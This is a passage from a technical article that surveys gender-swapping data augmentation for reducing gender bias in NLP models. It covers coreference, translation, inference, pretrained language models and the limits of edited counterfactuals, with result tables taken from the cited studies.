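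The first system they tested represents words with pretrained embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from large amounts of text. The table compares grammar-aware swapping with an older remedy, which removes the gender component from the embeddings of neutral words.

| Training | F1 on ordinary test texts | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 67.2 | 3.00 |
| Adjusted embeddings | 67.1 | 2.03 |
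| Swapped copies added | 67.4 | 1.03 |
| Both | 67.1 | 0.51 |

Swapping removed about two thirds of the bias without reducing accuracy. It did almost as well on a second system, where bias fell from 2.95 to 0.93. Combining swapping with an adjustment of the embeddings after training gave that second system a bias of 2.03, this time in favour of "she" for every occupation, so two remedies for the same correlation can evidently overcorrect.

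Lu and colleagues also trained a small language model to predict the next word of a text. Naive swapping reduced its bias by 85%, and grammar-aware swapping reduced it by 46%. The comparison favours naive swapping because the bias measure uses the same naive swap, but it also suggests that the exception for names leaves much of the correlation in place.

### What to do about names

Suppose a corpus refers to executives as "he" 80 times and as "she" 20 times, and half of the executives in each group are named. Grammar-aware swapping changes the pronouns only for the unnamed half, so the copies contain 50 of each pronoun. The originals and copies together contain 130 "he" and 70 "she". The male share falls from 80% to 65%, and it would reach 50% only if the pronouns for named executives were swapped too.

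Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) independently developed gender swapping in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* and anonymised names. "John went to his house" becomes "E1 went to his house", and its gender-swapped copy is "E1 went to her house". Crowd workers supplied the swapping rules by rewriting gendered phrases for the opposite gender.

The same paper introduced WinoBias, a test of 3,160 sentences about people in 40 occupations. Half of the sentences match the gender stereotype for the occupation, based on US employment statistics, and half contradict it. In the harder type of sentence, working out whom the pronoun refers to requires knowledge of the world. For example, in "The lawyer hired the secretary because she had too much work", "she" refers to the lawyer. The table gives a neural system's F1 scores on these harder sentences and on OntoNotes, the ordinary benchmark its training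 data came from.

| Training | Stereotypical sentences | Anti-stereotypical sentences | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 76.0 | 49.4 | 67.7 |
| Anonymised names | 73.5 | 51.2 | 66.4 |
| Anonymised names, swapping | 65.1 | 59.2 | 66.2 |
| Anonymised names, adjusted embeddings | 67.2 | 59.3 | 66.5 |
| All three | 63.9 | 62.8 | 66.3 |

Each step removes a different source of the correlation. Anonymising removes the gender that a first name reveals, swapping balances the pronouns around each occupation, and adjusting the embeddings removes associations inherited from other texts. With all three steps, the gap between the two kinds of sentence fell from 26.6 points to 1.1, which is not statistically significant. The average over both kinds hardly changed, because the system lost 12 points on sentences that match the stereotype and gained 13 on sentences that contradict it.

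A test on ordinary text would have missed most of this. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders in the OntoNotes development texts, the system trained only with anonymised names scored 65.9, compared with 66.4 on the originals. Those texts usually contain enough other clues to show who is being referred to.

Anonymising also makes training texts less like the texts a system will process in use. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) points out that real texts contain names, so the correlations names carry remain when people use the system.

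*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) swaps names instead. It pairs the 2,500 most frequent male and female first names in US social security records, matching them by frequency and by how strongly each name indicates gender. Without the match on gender, John might become Taylor, a name that many men also have, and the swap would often fail to change the gender. Without the match on frequency, James might become the much rarer Sybil, which would then appear mostly in sentences originally written about men and could itself become a sign of them. A program that recognises names keeps the swap from changing words such as "rose" and "mark" when they are not names.

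Their second change is to replace texts instead of duplicating them. They toss a coin for each document to decide whether to swap its genders, as the photographers did for each cow. The corpus keeps its original size, and word counts stay natural, whereas duplication makes nearly every count an even number. But the genders are balanced only on average. If a rare word occurs in four documents, always near "he", there is a one in eight chance that it ends up near only one gender.

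Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested these changes on word embeddings rather than on coreference. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much more strongly male words are associated with mathematics than with art, compared with female words. A value of 0 means no bias.

| Treatment of the corpus | News articles | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.64 |
| Naive swapping | 0.67 | 1.58 |
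| Grammar-aware swapping | 1.16 | 1.52 |
| Words and names swapped, copies added | −0.49 | 1.06 |
| Words and names swapped, texts replaced | −0.19 | 1.05 |

On the news articles, exempting words linked to names eliminated most of the benefit of naive swapping, while swapping the names removed the bias or slightly reversed it. On Wikipedia, much of the bias remained.

Embeddings can also contain indirect bias, when words such as "football" and "business" lie close together because both occur in texts about men. To measure this, Hall Maudslay and colleagues grouped the 1,000 most gendered words into clusters and checked how well the clusters matched the words' original gender associations. Swapping names and replacing texts reduced the match by 58% for the news articles and 39% for Wikipedia. A classifier could still recover the original association of 88.9% of such words on Wikipedia. Some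 of this may not be bias, since "engineer" and "car" would probably be close together even if half of all engineers were women.

The word lists also have gaps. Lu and colleagues' list pairs "manager" with "manageress", which treats "manager" as a male word although it now applies to anyone. The pairs leave out people who are neither men nor women. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) partly addresses this omission by adding training sentences with singular "they".

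### Languages with grammatical gender

In Spanish, articles and adjectives agree with the noun, so changing one word is not enough. Replacing "ingeniero" (male engineer) with "ingeniera" in "el ingeniero experto" gives "el ingeniera experto", which is ungrammatical. Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, therefore re-inflect the whole sentence. Their example is "El ingeniero alemán es muy experto" ("The German engineer is very skilled"):

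1. A parser finds the grammatical links between the words, their dictionary forms, and their tags, such as "masculine, singular".
2. The program changes the tag of "ingeniero" to feminine.
3. A statistical model infers which other tags must change. The article "el" and the adjectives "alemán" and "experto" become feminine, while "es" and "muy" have no gender and stay as they are.
4. A second model produces the new word forms, giving "La ingeniera alemana es muy experta".

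In the third step, the probability of a set of tags m is proportional to a product over the grammatical links:

∏ φ(mᵢ) ψ(mᵢ, mⱼ)

The factor ψ is large when the tags of two linked words agree. The factor φ is α if a word keeps its original tag and 1 if it changes. Zmigrod and colleagues set α to about 2.7, so a word changes gender only if the gain from better agreement exceeds that factor, which keeps the edit small.

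On hand-corrected test sentences, the method produced the right form for 90% of words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. It failed to make necessary changes more often than it made wrong ones. For example, in "él es un ingeniero y escritor" ("he is an engineer and a writer"), it may change "ingeniero" but leave "escritor" masculine, because two joined nouns can refer to people of different genders.

The researchers then trained language models on Wikipedia sentences in four languages and compared the log-probabilities of masculine and feminine phrases. Re-inflection reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. In Spanish, "el ingeniero bueno" ("the good male engineer") initially had a log-probability 3.7 higher than the feminine "la ingeniera buena". Re-inflection reduced the gap to 2.0. After naive swapping, the gap was 3.8 according to the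 paper's log-probabilities, although the paper reports it as 6.2. Naive swapping also made the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" more probable than the correct masculine phrase.

### Machine translation

In translation, the label is itself a text with gendered words, so swapping gender in the source sentence can change it. If the doctor in an English sentence becomes a woman, the correct German translation changes from "der Arzt" to "die Ärztin". To break the spurious link between a profession and the gender of its translation, the engineer has to change both sides of the training pair consistently.

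Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, swapped the gender in the English sentences and translated the results with their existing system. They then trained the system further on the original and swapped pairs. The table gives the percentage of translations with the correct gender on WinoMT, a test of 3,888 English sentences in which a pronoun reveals the gender of a person in a given occupation.

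| Further training data | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 49.6 | 51.3 |
| Original sentences with gendered words | 60.7 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| The same and swapped copies | 64.0 | 52.8 | 48.3 |
| 388 handcrafted sentences | 78.3 | 68.6 | 65.7 |

Swapping improved on the unswapped sentences only in German, and it did harm in Hebrew, probably because the system that translated the swapped sentences was already biased and gave many of the copies a wrong label. Hebrew had the weakest system, trained on only 185,000 sentence pairs.

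The handcrafted sentences all have the form "The engineer finished his work" or "The engineer finished her work", and people had checked their translations. These sentences worked far better, which suggests that correct labels mattered more than variety or quantity. General translation quality fell by about one to two points on BLEU, a standard 100-point measure of similarity to human translations. Saunders and Byrne avoided this loss by letting the retrained system choose only among differently gendered versions of the original system's translation. Accuracy was then 74.5% in German, 64.2% in Spanish and 58.4% in Hebrew.

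Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023) produced better labels in *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* by re-inflecting existing human translations with Zmigrod and colleagues' method. They used only short sentences with one profession, one gendered pronoun and no names. About 400 to 1,000 sentence pairs per language, including the originals, raised accuracy from 55.8% to 77.2% in Spanish, from 53.5% to 70.6% in French and from 41.2% to 57.3% in Italian. Translation quality hardly changed.

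The French system also began to mistranslate "she" as "il" ("he"), which Naik and colleagues traced to mismatched swaps. In one sentence, "He didn't wait around for the reporter to come calling," the program changed "he" to "she" in English but changed the reporter's gender, not his, in French. The copy therefore paired "she" with "il". Spanish and Italian often omit the subject pronoun, which probably explains why the error did not appear in those languages.

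The accuracy figures may also overstate what the systems learned. When a sentence about a hairdresser and a driver contained "she", the retrained French systems translated both people as women. WinoMT counts this as correct because it checks only the person the pronoun refers to.

### Natural language inference

Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2021), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference*, fine-tuned pretrained models on SNLI or MNLI and then tested them. They paired each premise, such as "A nurse is sitting on a bench in the park", with two hypotheses, one that the text talks about a female occupation and one that it talks about a male occupation. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between the entailment probabilities of the two hypotheses, before and after the researchers added gender-swapped sentences to the training data. The premises came from the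 same source as the training data.

| Model | SNLI: before | SNLI: after | MNLI: before | MNLI: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 43.0 | 35.0 | 24.1 | 14.6 |
| RoBERTa | 27.2 | 34.0 | 21.9 | 21.0 |
| BART | 34.9 | 31.7 | 16.3 | 21.3 |

BERT improved on both data sets, and accuracy on the ordinary task stayed about the same. The paper describes slight improvements for RoBERTa and BART on most measures, but on this measure RoBERTa got worse with SNLI and BART with MNLI. The pattern was the same for premises from other sources.

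Sharma and colleagues attribute the weaker results to bias that RoBERTa and BART acquired from their pretraining text, which swapping the task data does not change. That is plausible, but they did not test it, and BERT had also been pretrained on ordinary text. In the bias measure, the correct answer is "neutral" because neither hypothesis follows from the premise, but the researchers removed that option and made the models choose between entailment and contradiction. Some of the differences may therefore reflect how a model behaves when it cannot give the right answer.

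### When gender is not spurious

CDA assumes that the correct label stays the same when gender changes. This assumption fails in tasks where gender is a causal feature, because swapping removes its link to the label. For example, suppose a classifier predicts diagnoses from notes about abdominal pain. Among 100 notes about women, 30 have the diagnosis "ovarian cyst", and among 100 notes about men, none do. Adding a swapped copy of every note gives 30 cases among 200 notes for each gender. The best classifier on this data that uses only the patient's gender predicts a 15% chance of an ovarian cyst for everyone, which is half the true rate for women and far too high for men.

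In other cases, swapping gender leaves the label correct but makes the sentence false or absurd. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut et al., 2019) gives the example of "she gave birth" becoming "he gave birth". In coreference resolution, the pronoun still refers to the same person, so the swap has little direct effect on the label. A language model has no separate label, so it learns the altered sentence itself.

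Swapped pronouns can also conflict with the gender a name suggests. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports a manual check of 500 sentences that were gender-swapped using a word list.

The check in that paper found 22 incorrect sentences (4.4%), most of which used the wrong pronoun for a named person, such as "she" for the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia. Also swapping the first name would fix the grammar, but the sentence would then describe a player who does not exist. This would harm a model trained to answer questions about baseball, but not one trained to link pronouns to people.

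*Counter-GAP* (2023), a set of swapped sentences for testing coreference systems, treats a copy as invalid if the swap contradicts common knowledge, for instance by changing the gender of a historical person, or if it changes the correct answer or leaves it undetermined. Excluding such copies keeps the labels accurate, but the sentences left unswapped keep any spurious correlations they contain, as with Lu and colleagues' exception for names.

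Language models can make the swap more sensitive to context. In *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025), swapping pronouns narrowed the accuracy gap between genders on a classification task but lowered overall accuracy to 95.6%. Training on copies rewritten by a language model also narrowed the gap, and gave the highest accuracy of the methods compared.

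## Gender swapping in pretrained language models

A coreference or NLI system trained on swapped text can still inherit gender bias from the pretrained language model it is built on. Sharma and colleagues suspected this of RoBERTa and BART. Several groups have therefore swapped gender in the general text used to train language models. BERT is trained to predict hidden words and GPT-2 to predict the next word, so each word in the text is in turn the correct answer.

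The swap weakens every association with gender because there is no separate label to preserve. It makes "he" and "she" equally common near "nurse", as intended, but also near "gave birth".

Pretraining also uses too much text for anyone to check the swaps by hand (RoBERTa's fills 160 gigabytes), and repeating the training is expensive. Released models already contain gender associations. It is cheaper to continue training an existing model on swapped text. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) does this with BERT and three related models.

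### Swapping from the start or afterwards

Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, tried both options. When they continued training existing models, they used only the swapped copies. This changed the models more but sometimes overcorrected, associating occupations with the opposite gender.

A simple calculation suggests why. If 90% of the pronouns near "nurse" are "she" in the original text, the share is 10% in the gender-swapped copies and 50% in the originals and copies together. A model that starts at 90% and trains only on the copies moves past 50% towards 10%, so the result depends on when training stops.

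For training from scratch, Webster and colleagues therefore kept the originals alongside the copies. They measured gender associations in three ways:

- In coreference resolution, they correlated a model's tendency to link "she" to an occupation with the share of women in that occupation in the US.
- In sentence similarity, they compared "A nurse is walking" with "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking", and correlated the difference between the two scores with the same statistics.
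- In sentence completion, they gave the model sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college". They counted the completions per sentence template that were significantly more common for one gender.

The table gives the results for the large versions of BERT and ALBERT, a related model with fewer parameters. A value of 0 means no association.

| Measure | BERT: ordinary text | BERT: swapped text | ALBERT: ordinary text | ALBERT: swapped text |
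|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Completions after gendered nouns | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Completions after names | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.7 |

Accuracy on the tasks fell by a point at most. The associations weakened mainly for words on the swapping list, which contained no names.

Webster and colleagues also continued training BERT with only the names beginning with A to M swapped. When they drew the gender of each new name at random, the number of gendered completions fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for those names and from 2.5 to 2.0 for names beginning with N to Z. They conclude that swapping weakens the link between a context and gender in general, not just the link between a context and particular names.

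The evidence for this is mixed, because always choosing a name of the opposite gender worked less well (2.6 and 2.3). When the originals are kept, opposite-gender names balance the genders exactly in every context, while random names leave 75% of the names with their original gender. Even replacing names with others of the same gender lowered the first figure to 2.5, so part of the improvement does not come from breaking the link to gender.

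Each of these figures also comes from a single pretraining run. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, pretrained BERT 25 times with different random starting points. The coreference correlation ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the runs, with an average of 0.42, so a difference between two individual models may be due to chance. Training the models for another 50,000 steps on swapped text lowered the average to 0.26, a statistically significant reduction. Training 25 new models on swapped text for two million steps each gave an average of 0.19, which did not differ significantly from the result of continued training. Continued training thus achieved about 70% of the reduction with 2.5% of the steps.

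### What the bias benchmarks measure

Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, compared CDA with four other methods on BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. For CDA, they continued training each model on English Wikipedia with swapped sentences. They used three benchmarks:

- SEAT measures how strongly a model's representations associate gendered words with topics such as family or career.
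- StereoSet gives the percentage of sentences in which a model prefers a stereotypical word to an anti-stereotypical one.
- CrowS-Pairs gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model prefers the stereotypical version.

The table shows the results for gender. The best score is 0 on SEAT and 50% on the other two. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and GLUE is a standard set of language tasks.

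| Measure | BERT | BERT with CDA | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAT | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| StereoSet | 60.3% | 59.6% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 57.3% | 56.1% | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 4.1 | 30.2 | 35.3 |
| GLUE average | 77.7 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 74.2 |

CDA had little effect on the two stereotype scores, and the SEAT scores got worse. Self-Debias was the most consistent method. It leaves the model unchanged and lowers the probability of words the model would use if asked to write discriminatory text.

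Most of the changes in GPT-2 probably came from the extra training on Wikipedia rather than from swapping, because another of the methods had similar effects without any swaps. That method also continues training on Wikipedia, but it switches off more of the network's connections at random instead of swapping words. It also raised GPT-2's SEAT score to 0.48. It lowered GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score for religion from 62.9% to 52.4%, while CDA for religion, which swaps words such as "church" and "mosque", lowered it to 51.4%. A fair test of swapping needs a comparison model that trains for equally long on unswapped text.

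Small changes in these scores mean little. CrowS-Pairs has only 105 pairs about religion, so CDA's improvement of 11 points amounts to 12 pairs. *GRADIEND* (2025) retested CDA on GPT-2 and found that the StereoSet gender score fell from 62.6% to 61.5%, with margins of error of about two points, whereas Meade and colleagues had found a rise.

Meade and colleagues also doubt that the benchmarks are valid. The original GPT-2 showed no significant gender bias on any of six SEAT tests, which they consider a reason to distrust SEAT. A model that chooses words at random gets the ideal StereoSet score of 50%, so a method can improve the score by making the model worse. They conclude that the benchmarks can reveal bias but cannot show that a model is free of it.

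### Rewriting with a trained model

Poor swaps might explain some of the weak results. In *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022) trained a model to rewrite texts instead of using a word list. For training data, they paid 524 crowd workers to produce 98,583 rewritten texts, changing only a person's gender, race or age. The model takes a text, a word in it that refers to a person, and a new attribute, then rewrites every expression that refers to that person. It correctly changed "her friends cheek" to "his friends cheek", where a rule-based program produced "him friends cheek". It can also rewrite a person as non-binary.

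The researchers then applied it to RoBERTa's training text and pretrained a new model, FairBERTa, on the result. They replaced passages instead of adding copies, so the amount of text stayed the same. The table compares the two models after training on a small and a large corpus. The association rows give the percentage of pairs of descriptions of people for which the model rated otherwise identical sentences significantly differently.

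| Measure | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB | RoBERTa, 160 GB | FairBERTa, 160 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associations: gender | 36.1 | 19.9 | 40.6 | 35.7 |
| CrowS-Pairs: gender | 52.3 | 51.9 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Associations: race | 27.3 | 23.8 | 28.4 | 27.6 |
| CrowS-Pairs: race | 55.0 | 55.0 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| Associations: age | 42.9 | 38.9 | 36.4 | 41.7 |
| GLUE average | 83.3 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 84.7 |

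FairBERTa improved on both gender measures without losing accuracy, but the results for race and age were mixed. The improvement in gender associations was 16 points with the small corpus but only 5 with the large one. The RoBERTa model in the large-corpus comparison was an existing release rather than one trained alongside FairBERTa, so other differences in training may have affected the result.

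Like simpler swaps, the rewriting can produce people who never existed, such as a "King Victor" in place of Queen Victoria. Qian and colleagues accept this for fairness research but warn against using the method on data for detecting misinformation.

### Distillation and private fine-tuning

Swapping can also be used in distillation, where a small "student" model learns to reproduce the word probabilities of a larger "teacher", including any bias in them. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* made two changes to distillation, with GPT-2 as the teacher. One added gender-swapped copies of the training texts. The other combined the teacher's predictions for the original and swapped texts, usually by taking the larger of the two probabilities for each word and rescaling. If the teacher gives "nurse" a probability of 30% after "She works as a" and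 10% after "He works as a", the student learns from the 30% in both cases.

The researchers gave each student model over 10,000 openings about professions, such as "A flight nurse is a registered", and counted how many continuations had mostly male words and how many had mostly female words. For each profession they divided the smaller count by the larger, so a value of 1 means equal numbers.

| Training of the student | Average ratio | Lowest ratio for any profession | Perplexity |
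|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 0.49 | 0.24 | 40.9 |
| Combined teacher predictions | 0.57 | 0.31 | 41.1 |
| Swapped texts | 0.75 | 0.50 | 40.9 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.71 | 41.7 |

Combining the predictions had little effect by itself, probably because the student was still learning from the original texts. With both changes, the student wrote about the two genders almost equally often but became slightly worse at predicting text. However, the association between gendered names and career or family in its internal representations rose from 0.31 to 0.53, where 0 means no association.

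Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024), in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, studied bias amplified by differential privacy. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the finished model, by capping each example's influence during training and adding random noise. Unusual examples, such as sentences that contradict a stereotype, tend to require larger changes to the model, so the cap removes more of their influence.

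The researchers fine-tuned a small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and compared the toxicity of its continuations for prompts about men and women. Without privacy, continuations about women scored 0.016 higher on average. With privacy, the gap was between 0.052 and 0.087. Of the privacy settings, the strictest gave the smallest gap, which the explanation does not predict.

They then swapped 248 gendered words in copies of 0% to 100% of the training data and added the copies to the originals. All six of their bias measures fell. The more data they swapped, the less bias privacy added, but the correlation was strong only for the balance of male and female words (−0.97). The correlations for toxicity (−0.71) and negative sentiment (−0.28) could easily be due to chance, since there were only five levels of swapping. In a separate experiment, privacy raised the toxicity difference from 0.027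 to 0.098, and swapping lowered it to 0.065, removing a little under half of the increase.

### Adding context to the swapped sentences

Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, argue that word swaps damage language models because the swapped sentences are unlike the text on which the models originally trained. Their method, Context-CDA, has four steps:

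1. A program swaps the gendered words in sentences from news commentary, using a word list.
2. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a larger language model, rewrites each swapped sentence with more context.
3. The researchers sample several rewordings of each sentence and group those with the same meaning. They discard the 30% of sentences for which the smaller model's probability is spread most widely over different meanings.
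4. The smaller model trains on the remaining sentences.

They tested the method on BERT, GPT-2 and three other small models, the newest being Llama-3.2-1B. The main comparison is with the unmodified models and ordinary CDA. The language-modelling score in the table is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers a meaningful word to a meaningless one. The combined score is

language-modelling score × min(s, 100 − s) / 50

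where s is the StereoSet score, so an ideal model scores 100.

| Model | StereoSet | Language modelling | Combined | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, unmodified | 60.0 | 79.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 |
| BERT, CDA | 58.6 | 68.4 | 56.7 | 55.0 |
| BERT, Context-CDA | 57.8 | 78.7 | 66.5 | 53.4 |
| GPT-2, unmodified | 63.2 | 77.5 | 57.0 | 51.5 |
| GPT-2, CDA | 57.3 | 69.6 | 59.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-2, Context-CDA | 56.1 | 75.3 | 66.0 | 50.8 |

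Context-CDA improves on ordinary CDA mainly by preserving the ability to model language, as the stereotype scores differ by less than two points. The comparison does not separate the effect of swapping from that of rewriting. Doing so would require a model trained on rewritten but unswapped sentences. The rewriting may also introduce new bias, because Llama rewrites sentences after the gender has been swapped and may add different context for a woman than for a man.

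The comparison with other methods is unreliable. For GPT-2, Parihar and colleagues list combined scores of 73.2 for Self-Debias and 69.8 for SentenceDebias, which subtracts a gender component from a model's representations. Both scores are higher than Context-CDA's. The underlying figures match those of Meade and colleagues, but with the names of the two methods swapped. Meade and colleagues also gave the unmodified GPT-2 a language-modelling score of 91.0, while Parihar and colleagues gave it 77.5, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

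The same table contains a real example of the problem with random choices. INLP, a method that removes the information a classifier could use to recognise gender, has a nearly perfect StereoSet score of 49.2 with BERT, but its language-modelling score is 50.3, about what a model would get by guessing.

### From word associations to decisions

These experiments give good evidence that swapping can change word associations, although not on every benchmark. But changing a model's associations may not change its decisions. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, distinguish between harm caused by how a system portrays people and harm caused by how it distributes opportunities, such as jobs. Weakening the stereotypes in a model's text directly reduces the first kind of harm, but it reduces the second only if the model's decisions also change.

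Swapping genders in pretraining text does change some of a model's later decisions. In Webster and colleagues' sentence-similarity test, BERT's gender correlations grew as it trained on ordinary data for the task, but they stayed lower if its pretraining text had included swaps. The coreference results also come from systems trained on ordinary task data.

Results are worse for predicting people's professions from real biographies. The usual measure is the difference between how often the classifier recognises the correct profession for men and for women. Webster and colleagues measured how closely this difference followed the share of each gender in a profession, and found that swapping brought no improvement for BERT (0.29 before, 0.32 after) or ALBERT (0.36 before, 0.38 after). In the distillation study, the difference was 0.100 for the ordinary student and 0.102 for the student that wrote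 about men and women almost equally often. Context-CDA did no better than ordinary CDA on this test.

The biographies probably explain this, because they link gender to profession and nobody had swapped their gendered words. A classifier can learn the link from them even if the pretrained model did not have it. Removing words such as "she" and "Mrs" from the biographies lowered the difference to 0.066 with almost no loss of accuracy, so editing the task data was more effective than editing the pretraining text.

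Qian and colleagues compared the two by rewriting test examples from five GLUE tasks and counting how often a classifier changed its answer. This rate estimates how often the classifier violates counterfactual invariance. The table gives the rate, as a percentage, for models pretrained on the large corpus.

| Pretraining text | Ordinary task data | Rewritten task data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (RoBERTa) | 4.7 | 3.2 |
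| Rewritten (FairBERTa) | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Rewriting the task data alone achieved as much as rewriting both, but lowered average GLUE accuracy by about 0.4 points. The same rewriting model produced the training and test examples, so the improvement might be smaller for other kinds of changes. Some of the changed answers may also be correct, if the rewriting altered a sentence's meaning.

For current chat models, researchers increasingly test decisions directly. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models identical résumés under different names and asks how qualified the candidates are. It concludes that measuring bias requires many kinds of questions, so good results on one benchmark are weak evidence about a model in use. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) compares CDA on the task data with removing stereotypes from the model beforehand. Removing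 stereotypes generally made decisions fairer than CDA did, and did so more consistently. This suggests that changing a model's associations can affect its decisions, even though swapping genders in pretraining text did not help with the biographies.

None of the evidence supports the stronger claim that a model no longer uses gender. Even with rewritten text at both stages, FairBERTa changed 3.2% of its answers. A language model, like a coreference system, needs gender to match pronouns to nouns. The realistic aim is a model that ignores gender only where it is irrelevant, and a word list cannot identify those cases.

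## When an edited example is not a true counterfactual

Changing "he" to "she" leaves the rest of a sentence as it was, but the author might have written a different sentence about a woman. The true counterfactual is the sentence that the same author would have written about a woman in otherwise the same circumstances. These include the author's mood, habits and intentions, which datasets rarely record. In the small model with X₁, Y and X₂, abduction recovered the exact noise because we knew the equations. Nobody knows the equations behind a film review, and several sets of circumstances may fit the same text.

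Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, explain that two causal models can agree about every intervention and still disagree about individual cases. Suppose a hospital assigns two caregivers to patients at random, and half of each caregiver's notes are long. The patient alone might determine the length, so that both caregivers would write long notes about the same patients. Or each caregiver might write long notes about exactly the patients for whom the other would write short ones. The hospital's records would look the same either way, and collecting more of them would not help, so an editor who rewrites one caregiver's long note in the other's style can't know whether to shorten it.

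Even when a language model wrote the text, the model's probabilities alone do not determine the counterfactual. Ravfogel and colleagues had to assume that the model chooses each word by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. They could then infer noise that would have produced an existing text, alter the model, and generate the text again with the same noise. Alterations meant to affect only gender also changed unrelated continuations.

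A wrong guess about one note may do no harm, because augmentation only has to imitate an intervention on the whole collection. If length is unrelated to the diagnosis, shortening the notes and keeping their length both give the right mix of notes and labels. Wrong guesses become a problem when they all err in the same direction.

### Guessing the context

Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, study an editor who always assumes the most likely context. The editor may be a person, a program or a language model. Given an input x, this "context-guessing machine" first picks the most probable value of the spurious attribute Z,

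z*(x) = argmax P(Z = z | X = x)

and then writes the counterfactual as if Z had certainly been z*. A true counterfactual would take every value of Z that could have produced x into account.

In their example, a classifier predicts whether a product review is helpful. Helpfulness depends only on the review's content, and the spurious attribute is whether the writer likes the product. Half of all writers like the product. Nine in ten writers are sincere, and the rest are sarcastic. The shares below assume that sarcasm is unrelated to liking the product.

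| Writer | Opinion | Tone of the review | Share of reviews | Tone had the opinion been the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Likes it | Positive | 45% | Negative |
| Sincere | Dislikes it | Negative | 45% | Positive |
| Sarcastic | Dislikes it | Positive | 5% | Neutral |
| Sarcastic | Likes it | Neutral | 5% | Positive |

A positive review has a 0.45/0.50 = 90% chance of coming from a sincere admirer, so the context-guessing machine rewrites every positive review in a negative tone. For one positive review in ten, the true counterfactual is neutral. The edits therefore teach the classifier to treat positive and negative versions of the same content alike, but not to treat neutral versions the same way. If the product later attracts many sarcastic admirers, the edits won't stop the classifier from misjudging their reviews.

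The example works only if the training data contains no neutral reviews. An editor given a neutral review would correctly infer that its writer was a sarcastic admirer and would write a positive version. That would link neutral reviews to positive ones and, through them, to negative ones. Mouli and colleagues' formal definition covers every possible input, so by that definition the edits in this example do give invariance. In practice, neutral reviews are rare, so a small data set could easily lack them.

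A numerical example in their appendix does not have this gap. Let x = z + 2u, where z is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the noise u is 1, 0 or −1 with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Input x | Contexts that fit | Edit under the likelier context | Edit under the other context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | z = 1 | 1 | none |
| 1 | z = −1 (2/3), z = 1 (1/3) | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | z = 1 (2/3), z = −1 (1/3) | −3 | 1 |
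| −3 | z = −1 | −1 | none |

The machine's edits pair 3 with 1 and −3 with −1, but never 1 with −1. A predictor that gives one answer for positive inputs and another for negative ones therefore gives the same answer for every original and its edit. But its answer would change with z whenever u = 0, which is one case in five. True counterfactuals would also pair 1 with −1, which would link all four inputs and rule this predictor out. They would rule out every other non-constant predictor too, so the example shows a gap in the logic of augmentation but doesn't show that the machine's edits lose us a useful classifier.

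Mouli and colleagues' theorem, which applies to any structural causal model in which the attribute influences the input, is that training on such edits does not, in general, give counterfactual invariance. The machine's edits are always among the true counterfactuals, so they never impose more constraints than the true counterfactuals would, and the numerical example shows that they can impose fewer. The theorem therefore shows that the failure can happen, not that it always does. The failure does not occur when each text reveals its context, because the guess is then right. The paper contains no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how often human editors or language models make this mistake.

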